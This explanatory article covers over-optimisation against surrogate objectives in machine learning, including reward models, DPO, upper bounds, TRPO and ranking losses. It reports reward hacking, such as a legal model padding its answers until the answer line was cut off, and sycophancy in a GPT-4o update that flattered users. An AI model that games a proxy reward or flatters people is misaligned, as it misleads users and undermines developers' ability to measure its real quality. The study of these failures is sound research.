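# Over-optimisation against a surrogate objective: loose bounds, preference-based fine-tuning and regularisation

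## True objectives, surrogates and preference-based fine-tuning

Over-optimisation is a failure of machine-learning training in which the score that training optimises keeps improving while the quality it is meant to represent gets worse. It arises because developers can rarely compute what they want to improve. Nobody has a formula for the helpfulness of an answer, for example, so training optimises something that can be computed instead, such as a learned score or a mathematical bound. The effect is best known from fine-tuning language models on human preferences.

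Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately produced over-optimisation. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely. The score added up three surface features of a response: the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length. It did not depend on whether the answer was correct. During training, the average score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500 (chance) to 0.072.

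Accuracy was that far below chance on a yes-or-no question because the trained model mostly stopped giving answers. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but the experimenters cut every response off at 256 tokens (word fragments), and the score rewarded length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits. Responses grew until they hit the limit and the answer line was cut off. The share of responses with a readable answer dropped from 90% to 11%. That left about 35 responses, too few to show whether the model's legal ability had changed. Sahoo and Shenk also can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or merely ran out of room.

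### True objective, surrogate, bound and gap

The true objective is the quantity one wants to improve, written either as a loss $L$ to be lowered or as a reward to be raised. The surrogate is the tractable quantity that training optimises in its place. In the legal experiment, the surrogate is the surface score, but the true objective can be defined in more than one way. If it is accuracy, with a missing answer counted as a failure, it collapsed. Sahoo and Shenk also logged a signed score (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for none), which hardly moved. The test figures work out at about 0.10 before training and 0.03 after. A client might prefer the signed score because it treats no answer as better than a wrong one. How badly a run has gone therefore depends on the true objective, so it is worth choosing one before looking at any curves.

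Outside a laboratory, the true objective usually can't be observed directly, and the tests used to check a model are surrogates too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The released model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company blamed a combination of changes, so the clicks alone may not explain the model's behaviour.

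Some surrogates come with a guarantee. An upper bound is a surrogate $U$ that is never below the true loss, whatever the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$U(\theta) \ge L(\theta), \qquad g(\theta) = U(\theta) - L(\theta) \ge 0.$$

The gap is the difference $g = U - L$ between an upper bound $U$ and the true objective $L$. The bound is tight where the gap is zero and loose where it is large. Over-optimisation occurs when the surrogate still improves while the true objective gets worse. For an upper bound, $U$ falls while $L$ rises, so the gap must shrink by more than $U$ does.

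Papers on generative models tend to use losses, while papers on fine-tuning tend to use rewards. A reward is a loss with the sign flipped, $R = -L$. If $U$ is an upper bound on the loss, so that $U \ge L$, then $-U \le R$, and $-U$ is a lower bound on the reward. Minimising an upper bound on a loss is therefore the same as maximising a lower bound on a reward, and the gap is $U - L$ in both cases.

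A flawed surrogate does not always lead to over-optimisation. A proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong everywhere, but it ranks every output correctly, so picking outputs by it does no harm (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore goes too far when it states that too much training against a flawed scoring system will eventually lower a model's actual quality. Optimisation does harm when the error varies with something the model can produce more of, such as a particular word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and successive models mentioned them more often.

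### Goodhart's law and overfitting

Writers on machine learning usually describe all this as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures chosen as targets. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia traces the law to a paper Goodhart gave at the bank's Sydney conference that July, in which he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good one when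 it becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997, and neither version explains why this happens.

Over-optimisation is different from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. Lambert's *Over Optimization* explains that an overfitted model memorises its training examples, so its results improve on those and worsen on held-out ones, even though both sets measure the same task. The task is the right one, but there is too little data. In over-optimisation, the model gets better at the surrogate on both old and new examples, but the surrogate is the wrong measure. More data of the same kind cures overfitting, but it would not have helped the legal model, because extra questions scored on citations and length would still have carried no information about correctness.

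Over-optimisation is harder to separate from overfitting when the surrogate is itself learned from data, as with a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score responses. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, calls over-optimisation a measurement problem and not a generalisation problem, which seems too simple for learned surrogates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the failure to a shift in distribution, in which the reward model predicts preferences well on the kind of response it was trained on, but worse on the responses that the optimised model goes on to produce. The best evidence that scarce data can contribute to over-optimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large, fixed reward model to label every comparison and treated its score as the truth (the gold reward), so the labels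 reflected the true objective without noise. Smaller reward models trained on those labels still led to over-optimisation, but more comparisons made it milder. Finite preference data can thus cause both problems, because the reward model overfits its comparisons and the language model then over-optimises against the resulting errors.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model being fine-tuned is a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. To collect preference data, developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They record the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ as a preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

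Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Because only the difference counts, one can add any amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt without changing a single predicted choice. (The derivation of DPO below turns on this.)

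The reward model $r_\phi$ is the network that makes the recorded choices most likely under this assumption. Fitting it means minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with the average running over the preference pairs. The score it then gives to a new response is the proxy reward.

### The KL-regularised objective

The obvious next step is to train the policy for the highest proxy reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for holding it back. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it has seen, and an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is proportional to the KL divergence,

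$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\rm ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and otherwise positive. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. For a sense of scale, drawing 1,000 responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest score amounts to a policy about 6 nats away, by a formula that Gao and colleagues use.

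The KL-regularised objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\rm ref}).$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point and a small one lets it chase reward. The best policy has a closed form. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

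Substituting this into $J$ and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one.

That formula is enough to work through an example of over-optimisation by hand. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a prompt with three possible responses, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that is strongest in the third response, which gives 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst response therefore has the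 highest proxy reward, but it is rare, and the better of the two common responses has a higher proxy reward than the other. Putting these numbers into the closed form gives the following.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the worst response | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
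| 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

At first the policy gains by moving from the mediocre response to the good one, and proxy and truth rise together. Once that gain runs out, the only way to raise the proxy further is to move to the bad response. Between $\beta = 0.035$ and $\beta = 0.005$ the proxy rises by 0.015 and the true quality falls by 0.307. There is no sampling error anywhere in the example, so this is over-optimisation with no overfitting at all. The penalty helps here, but only if somebody picks a suitable $\beta$, and in practice nobody can see the column of true qualities. (Sahoo and Shenk's run had a KL penalty too, with $\beta = 0.02$.)

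### From the objective to the DPO loss

Training against a reward model takes two stages, fitting the model and then running reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reaches the same optimum in a single stage.

1. Take logarithms in the closed form and solve for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute.
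2. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference.
3. Replace the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. The difference in rewards becomes the margin,
$$m_\theta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$
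4. Choose the policy that makes the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising
$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big].$$

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities. Unlike the objective $J$, which averages over all the responses the policy might write, the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, note that the training loss can keep improving while the generated text gets worse than the starting model's.

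### Bounds, estimates and losses with a coefficient

Surrogates differ in how firmly they are tied to the true objective. The firmest tie is a proved bound, such as the likelihood bounds used to train diffusion models (image generators that learn to remove noise). The inequality $U \ge L$, where $U$ is the surrogate and $L$ is the true loss, holds for every parameter setting. It limits how high the true loss can be, but within that limit the loss can rise or fall.

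A reward model is a fitted estimate of the true reward, not a bound on it, so its score may be too high or too low. It tends to be accurate on responses like those in the preference data, but may not be once optimisation has moved the policy towards different responses.

The DPO loss is neither a bound on expected reward nor an estimate of it. What ties it to the true objective is a theorem of roughly this shape:

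$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le C \cdot \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that training returns, $\varepsilon$ is a statistical error that shrinks as preference pairs accumulate, and $C$ is a concentrability coefficient, a measure of how badly the data cover the responses a policy would produce. In its simplest form $C$ is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability in the data. If a policy gives probability 0.5 to a response that turns up in the data once in 2,000 draws, the ratio is 1,000. An error of 0.01 then allows a shortfall of 10, which rules out nothing when rewards run from 0 to 1.

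Guarantees also differ in which policies' coverage the coefficient measures. Barla and colleagues contrast guarantees that depend on coverage of a single policy, the good one that training is meant to match, with guarantees that depend on coverage of every policy training could return. Plain DPO has only the all-policy kind, so its guarantee can be vacuous even when the data cover the best policy thoroughly, because they cover some other policy badly.

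## How the true loss can rise while its upper bound falls

An upper bound $U = L + g$ can fall while the true loss $L$ rises only if the gap $g$ shrinks by more than the bound does. The converse also holds, because the changes between any two moments in training satisfy

$$\Delta L = \Delta U - \Delta g.$$

If $U$ falls by 2 while $g$ falls by 3, then $L$ rises by 1, and $U \ge L$ can still hold throughout.

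### A worked example

Take a model with a single parameter $x$, a true loss $L = x^2$ and a gap $g = (x-2)^2$. Adding them gives the upper bound $U = 2(x-1)^2 + 2$. The true loss is lowest at $x = 0$ and the bound is lowest at $x = 1$. Suppose training starts at $x = -2$ and increases $x$.

| $x$ | True loss $L$ | Gap $g$ | Upper bound $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
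| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Between −2 and 0, the bound falls by 16 because the gap shrinks by 12 and the loss falls by 4. Between 0 and 1, the bound falls by another 2 even though the loss rises by 1, because the gap shrinks by 3. The bound gets tighter throughout, including where the loss rises.

Whether over-optimisation occurs also depends on the starting point. A run that moves left from $x = 3$ to $x = 1$ lowers $U$ from 10 to 2 and $L$ from 9 to 1. It ends at the same imperfect point without over-optimisation, because $L$ was never lower earlier in the run.

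With many parameters, the same condition applies to gradients. A small step of gradient descent on $U$ raises $L$ when $\nabla L \cdot \nabla U < 0$, which is the same as $\nabla g \cdot \nabla U > \|\nabla U\|^2$. Far from the minimum of $U$, the condition is hard to meet because the right-hand side is usually large. Close to the minimum, $\nabla U$ is nearly zero and $\nabla g$ generally isn't, so a modest slope in the gap $g$ is enough. This is one reason to expect $L$ to rise while $U$ falls late in training.

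### What a valid bound still guarantees

Suppose the true loss begins to rise at parameters $\theta_s$, and at some later $\theta_t$ the bound is no higher than it was. Then

$$L(\theta_t) \le U(\theta_t) \le U(\theta_s) = L(\theta_s) + g(\theta_s).$$

The loss never exceeds the current value of $U$, so while $U$ falls, the loss can rise by at most the gap between the two at the point where the rise began. In the example, that gap is 4 and the loss rises by 1.

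A similar argument covers the end of training. Let $\theta_U$ minimise the bound and $\theta^*$ minimise the true loss. Because $U(\theta_U) \le U(\theta^*)$,

$$L(\theta_U) - L(\theta^*) \le g(\theta^*) - g(\theta_U) \le g(\theta^*).$$

The excess loss at the surrogate's minimum is at most the gap at the true optimum minus the gap at the surrogate's minimum, and this difference is at most the gap at the true optimum. In the example, the excess, the difference and the gap at the true optimum are 1, 3 and 4. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, both bounds increase by $\varepsilon$. The difference is the most informative of the three quantities because it depends on how the gap varies and not on how big it is, so a gap of one million at every point allows no excess.

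The true loss can therefore rise while a valid upper bound on it keeps falling, but it can't rise without limit. Both guarantees are limited because they are stated in terms of a gap that developers usually can't compute and that may be large.

### One-sided certificates

The second guarantee leaves little slack in the worst case. Bounja, Achchab and Sakat (2026), in *One-sided certification of surrogate near-minimizers*, construct a pair of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that comes close to its limit. With the true minimum set to zero, they are

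$$L(x) = (M-1)x + x^2, \qquad U(x) = M + (x-1)^2,$$

for any $M \ge 1$. The gap works out at $(M+1)(1-x)$, so $U$ is a valid upper bound. Put $M = 100$. Moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ lowers the bound from 101 to 100 and raises the true loss from 0 to 100, where the guarantee would have allowed 101. Both functions are smooth bowls with the same curvature, so nothing about their shape gives the problem away. And at $x = 1$, the point that minimises $U$, the gap is zero. A developer who checked the bound at the final model would find it exact.

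Bounja and colleagues use the pair to prove an impossibility. Suppose one can compare the true loss with the surrogate only at the points that minimising the surrogate selects, and the comparison is one-sided: it asks only how far the loss exceeds the surrogate there. This information gives no finite guarantee, since $M$ can be any size. One extra number is enough to repair it, namely an upper limit on the surrogate's minimum value. Let $m$ be that minimum, let $\ell$ be a floor that the true loss never goes below, and let $\delta$ be the largest amount by which $L$ exceeds $\max(U, \ell)$ among the points where $U \le m + \varepsilon$. Every such point $\hat{x}$ satisfies

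$$L(\hat{x}) \le \max(m + \varepsilon,\ \ell) + \delta.$$

For a valid upper bound, $\delta$ is zero, and the result places the loss between the floor and the surrogate's value. This is the strongest guarantee that the same numbers allow, even if it sounds trivial, because Bounja and colleagues construct cases that reach equality. For the pair above, the upper limit is 100, which equals the true loss. For $L = x^2$, the limit is 2, while the true loss is 1.

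The certificate also covers surrogates that are not upper bounds, with $\delta$ accounting for the amount by which they fall below the true loss. Only the surrogate's values at the selected points matter, so it may be very inaccurate elsewhere. If both functions have known limits on their curvature, the worst case can shrink further, in one example from 0.75 to 0.43. But this improvement requires the surrogate's minimum to lie below the floor, which never happens with a valid upper bound.

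Finding $\delta$ is the hard part. Bounja and colleagues propose evaluating both functions on a grid and adding an allowance for how much they can change between grid points. Their demonstration uses 1,001 points for one parameter. A grid with the same number of points along each of ten parameters would need about $10^{30}$ points. For a neural network, the theorem therefore identifies what one would have to know, but it can't yet be used as a test.

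### How the protection is lost

Each guarantee above depends on $U \ge L$ holding at every point the argument uses. In practice that can fail in several ways.

- The inequality may point the wrong way. The line $2x - 1$ is never above $x^2$, so it is a lower bound on the loss in the example. Lowering it pushes $x$ towards minus infinity, and the true loss grows without limit. Raising an upper bound in the hope of raising the loss beneath it is the same mistake, and some methods for fine-tuning diffusion models come close to it.
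- The bound may hold only near the point where somebody built it, while training moves on.
- Developers may have estimated the surrogate from limited data, as with a reward model, so that the inequality holds on the sample and fails elsewhere.
- The loss may constrain a difference and not its parts. The DPO loss falls as the margin between two responses widens, and the margin can widen while both responses become less likely.

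### Rebuilding the bound at each step

A bound that holds only locally is still useful if training rebuilds it often enough. Majorisation-minimisation is the general recipe. At the current parameters $\theta_t$, construct a function $U_t$ that is never below $L$ and equals $L$ at $\theta_t$. Move to any $\theta_{t+1}$ that lowers $U_t$, then construct a new function there. Each step satisfies

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) \le U_t(\theta_{t+1}) \le U_t(\theta_t) = L(\theta_t),$$

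so the true loss can't rise. This is the first guarantee again, with a gap of zero at the starting point.

The worked example is this recipe without the rebuilding. The function $x^2 + (x - x_t)^2$ is never below $x^2$ and equals it at $x_t$, and the bound $U$ is that function with $x_t$ fixed at 2. A run that starts at 2 and rebuilds the bound after each minimisation goes through $x = 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25$, with losses of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.06. If it keeps the original bound, it stops at $x = 1$. A run that starts at −2 with the bound built at 2 starts where the bound is above the loss, so the loss can rise even as the bound falls.

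### Trust-region policy optimisation

Reinforcement learning supplies the best-known attempt to train neural networks this way. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, wanted to know how far a policy can move before data collected from the old policy stop being a reliable guide. Their policies act through a sequence of states. (For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far and an action is the next token.) The true objective is the return $\eta$, the expected total reward, with rewards $t$ steps ahead discounted by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma < 1$. The advantage $A_{\rm old}(s,a)$ measures how much better an action is than the old policy's average in that state. An exact identity links the two policies:

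$$\eta(\pi) = \eta(\pi_{\rm old}) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A_{\rm old}(s,a),$$

where $\rho_\pi(s)$ counts the discounted visits that the new policy makes to state $s$. Nobody knows those visits before running the new policy. The surrogate $S(\pi)$ therefore uses the old policy's visits, $\rho_{\rm old}$, in their place. At the old policy $S$ has the same value and the same gradient as $\eta$, so a small enough step that raises $S$ also raises the return. The trouble is that this gives no idea how small is small enough.

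Schulman and colleagues answered with a lower bound on the return, the counterpart of an upper bound on a loss:

$$\eta(\pi) \ge S(\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\rm old}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

with $A_{\max}$ the largest advantage in absolute size. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first action on which the two policies differ, but not for later ones. Its error comes only from runs in which they differ at least twice, and these are rare when the policies are close. At $\pi = \pi_{\rm old}$ the divergence is zero and the bound touches the return. Maximising the right-hand side and then rebuilding it can therefore never lower the true return. (*Trust Region Policy Optimization* calls this minorisation-maximisation, because it maximises a lower bound. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*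 (2016) puts the same argument in terms of a loss and a majoriser.)

The algorithm used in practice departs from this theorem in three ways, all of which Schulman and colleagues acknowledge. First, a penalty with the constant $C$ would make steps tiny, so they replaced it with a fixed limit on the divergence, 0.01 in their robot experiments. Second, they limited the average divergence across states, because limiting the maximum would require one constraint per state. Third, the theorem assumes exact advantages, but the algorithm estimates them from samples.

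The first departure alone voids the guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, $C$ is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$. A step that uses the full limit of 0.01 then has a penalty of at least 396 $A_{\max}$, while the surrogate's gain over the old policy can't exceed about 20 $A_{\max}$, so the bound allows a large fall in return. Averaging weakens the guarantee further in principle, because a policy can change drastically in a state it rarely visits and barely move the average. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a guarantee for the average-divergence version, but it only limits how much performance can degrade in a step and does not ensure improvement.

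TRPO worked well anyway. It learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation, while a version with a fixed penalty coefficient failed to learn hopping or walking gaits that moved forward. Schulman and colleagues could test the maximum-divergence version only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned a little more slowly than TRPO. These results support limiting the step size, but they can't confirm the bound because it didn't apply to the algorithm as run.

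*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) mapped the surrogate and the true reward around policies for a simulated humanoid. With the usual sample sizes, the surrogate became much less predictive of the true reward as training went on. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports from earlier work that even with many samples, reward may not rise when the surrogate does, which suggests that sampling noise isn't the whole explanation.

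The same bound still motivates algorithms for training language models, as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, but it suits that setting poorly. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of training uses no discounting. The bound's constant is infinite when $\gamma = 1$, so responses of finite length need a different bound. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the classical finite-length bound to a response of 4,096 tokens, with a divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token. The bound allows the surrogate's error to be as large as 1,677, even though the reward never exceeds 1.

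Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds, the best of which reduces 1,677 to 4.1 under further assumptions about the divergence. They call their guarantees the first non-vacuous ones for long responses, but 4.1 is also vacuous by the standard they use to reject 1,677. One of their formulas, $\tfrac{4}{3}T^{3/2}\delta$ for $T$ tokens and a per-token limit $\delta$, falls below 1 at this length only when $\delta$ is under about 0.000003. Their method discards every response in which any token exceeds the limit, and it stabilised training on mathematics problems. But that experiment used a limit of 0.05, about 500 times looser than the one used to calculate 1,677. As with TRPO, the theory led to a useful algorithm but doesn't explain its success.

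### How far a surrogate's ordering can be trusted

An upper bound errs on one side only. A fitted score can be too high or too low, and a different guarantee applies. Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization*, consider a surrogate score $\hat{f}$ that is within $e$ of the true score $f$ at every point the search can reach. For any two such points,

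$$\Big|\big(\hat{f}(x_1) - \hat{f}(x_2)\big) - \big(f(x_1) - f(x_2)\big)\Big| \le 2e,$$

because each point contributes an error of at most $e$. A surrogate lead of more than $2e$ is therefore a real lead. A smaller one may be a reversal. If $e = 0.1$, two designs truly worth 0.50 and 0.54 can score 0.60 and 0.44, so that the worse one leads by 0.16.

So if the surrogate score hasn't dropped during training, the true score can have fallen by at most $2e$, and a surrogate improvement smaller than $2e$ is no evidence of progress. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) states the equivalent result that a surrogate can misrank two points whose true values differ by $\gamma$ or more only if it is wrong by at least $\gamma/2$ at one of them.

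The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because any error that two points share cancels when they are compared. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which studies AI models as stand-ins for human judges, compares this to two miscalibrated thermometers that still rank temperatures correctly. The proxy ranks two points in the wrong order only if their errors differ by more than their true values do. In the three-response example of the previous section, the proxy was 0.28 too low for the best response and 0.24 too high for the worst. The errors differ by 0.52 and the true qualities by 0.50, so the worst response came out ahead by 0.02.

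The condition is hard to meet because it covers every point the search can reach. A developer can measure average error on held-out data, but an optimiser selects for high scores, and some of the highest may be errors. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues keep their surrogate fixed during the search, but they note that this does not prevent exploitation, because the search can still move into regions where the surrogate is inaccurate. Their method searches through a diffusion model that tends to propose designs resembling the data. When used to design laser pulses for fusion, it raised neutron yield by 18.0%, compared with 2.3% for plain gradient ascent on the same surrogate. This fits the theory, but designs that broke physical limits counted as no gain, so gradient ascent may have done worse as much because of invalid designs as because of surrogate error.

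### A loose bound that leads to good decisions

A loose bound can still be safe to optimise against, as Dean, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-LLM Query Optimization*. They consider classifying an item by querying several language models, possibly many times each. The goal is to find the cheapest plan that keeps the probability of error below a set tolerance whatever the true label is. Computing that probability exactly means summing over every possible set of answers, and finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard (no efficient algorithm is known). They replace the probability with an upper bound, which limits the chance that each wrong label beats the right one with a Chernoff bound (a standard exponential limit on the probability of rare events) and adds up these limits. Any plan that keeps this upper bound below the tolerance also keeps the true probability of error below it.

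The bound is loose for any given plan, and looser for larger plans. It shrinks at the correct exponential rate but can overstate each pairwise error probability by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of informative queries. Dean and colleagues nevertheless prove that the cost of the best plan under the bound, divided by the cost of the truly best plan, tends to 1 as the tolerance shrinks. Each extra round of queries cuts the bound by a constant factor, so about $\log n$ extra rounds are enough to offset the factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

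In a simplified case with a single model, let the bound after $n$ queries be $2^{-n}$ and the true error be $2^{-n}/\sqrt{n}$. The true error reaches a tolerance of one in a million after 18 queries, while the bound takes 20, or 11% more. For a tolerance of $10^{-30}$, the true error takes 97 queries and the bound takes 100, only 3% more, even though the bound now overstates the error tenfold.

Dean and colleagues call the relevant notion of tightness "decision-based rather than pointwise". Their theorem holds only for small enough tolerances, and it doesn't carry over directly to training losses because their bound appears in a constraint rather than in the quantity being minimised. It does show that a loose bound need not do harm. Bounja and colleagues give functions for which the bound is exact at the chosen point and the choice is still as bad as it could be, so tightness at that point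 doesn't guarantee a good choice. To show that training on a bound led to a worse choice, one has to compare the gap at the chosen point with the gap at a better one.

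## When a smooth ranking loss controls ranking errors

In preference learning, the true loss is often the share of pairs ranked wrongly, meaning pairs where the model scores the rejected response at least as high as the preferred one. Each pair has a margin $m$, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and counts as 0 if $m$ is positive and 1 otherwise. A small change in the parameters usually leaves every pair's count unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero and gradient descent can't minimise this loss. Training therefore minimises a loss that changes smoothly with the margin.

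### Two upper bounds on ranking error

The two best-known choices are the logistic loss and the hinge loss:

$$\log_2(1+e^{-m}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\,1-m).$$

Both losses equal 1 at a margin of zero, rise as the margin falls below zero, and are never negative. Each is therefore at least 1 on a wrongly ranked pair and at least 0 on any other, so its average over pairs is an upper bound on the share of pairs ranked wrongly.

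The DPO loss is the logistic loss in nats, which is only 0.693 at a margin of zero, so it must be divided by 0.693 to give an upper bound on the ranking error rate. For example, ten pairs with margins of −0.01 have an average DPO loss of 0.698 but an error rate of 100%. The bound is loose for much of training. Every margin is zero at the start of a DPO run, where the bound is 100%, and a loss of 0.5 nats still allows up to 72% of pairs to be wrong.

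Suppose two models score the same ten pairs.

| Margins | Logistic loss (nats) | Logistic loss (base 2) | Hinge loss | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on all ten | 0.644 | 0.930 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 3 on nine, −1 on the tenth | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.20 | 10% |

The second model does better on both surrogates but makes more errors. Its confidence on the nine easy pairs lowers the logistic loss by more than its mistake on the tenth raises it.

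Training can move from the first row to the second, over-optimising against a valid upper bound. For example, suppose a model has one parameter $s$ between 0 and 1, and its margins are $0.1 + 2.9s$ on nine pairs and $0.1 - 1.1s$ on the tenth. The logistic loss falls steadily as $s$ rises from 0 to 1, but the tenth pair becomes an error at $s = 1/11$.

The reversal depends on which models are available. If training could multiply the first model's margins by 30, all ten would be 3 and the loss would be 0.049 nats, well below the second model's. If training could set every margin freely, minimising the logistic loss would not require misranking any of these pairs.

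### Classification calibration

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out which losses have this property. Their subject is classification, but ranking a pair is the same problem, with the preferred response as the label. Let $\eta$ be the probability that people prefer the first response and let $\alpha$ be the model's score for the first minus its score for the second. A loss $\phi$ then has an expected value on this pair of

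$$\eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

The loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever $\eta \ne 1/2$, requiring $\alpha$ to be zero or have the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest achievable expected loss. For example, when $\eta = 0.7$, the expected logistic loss reaches its minimum of 0.611 nats at $\alpha = 0.85$. If $\alpha$ must be zero or negative, the lowest value is 0.693 nats, at $\alpha = 0$.

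A convex loss controls ranking errors if and only if it has a negative derivative at zero. The logistic and hinge losses both meet this condition. Bartlett and colleagues also give a strictly convex, decreasing loss that fails it, equal to $e^{-2\alpha}$ for $\alpha \le 0$ and $e^{-\alpha}$ above. Because this loss has a kink at zero, if between one third and two thirds of people prefer the first response, minimising the expected loss gives both responses the same score. A 60–40 preference and a 40–60 preference therefore both produce a tie.

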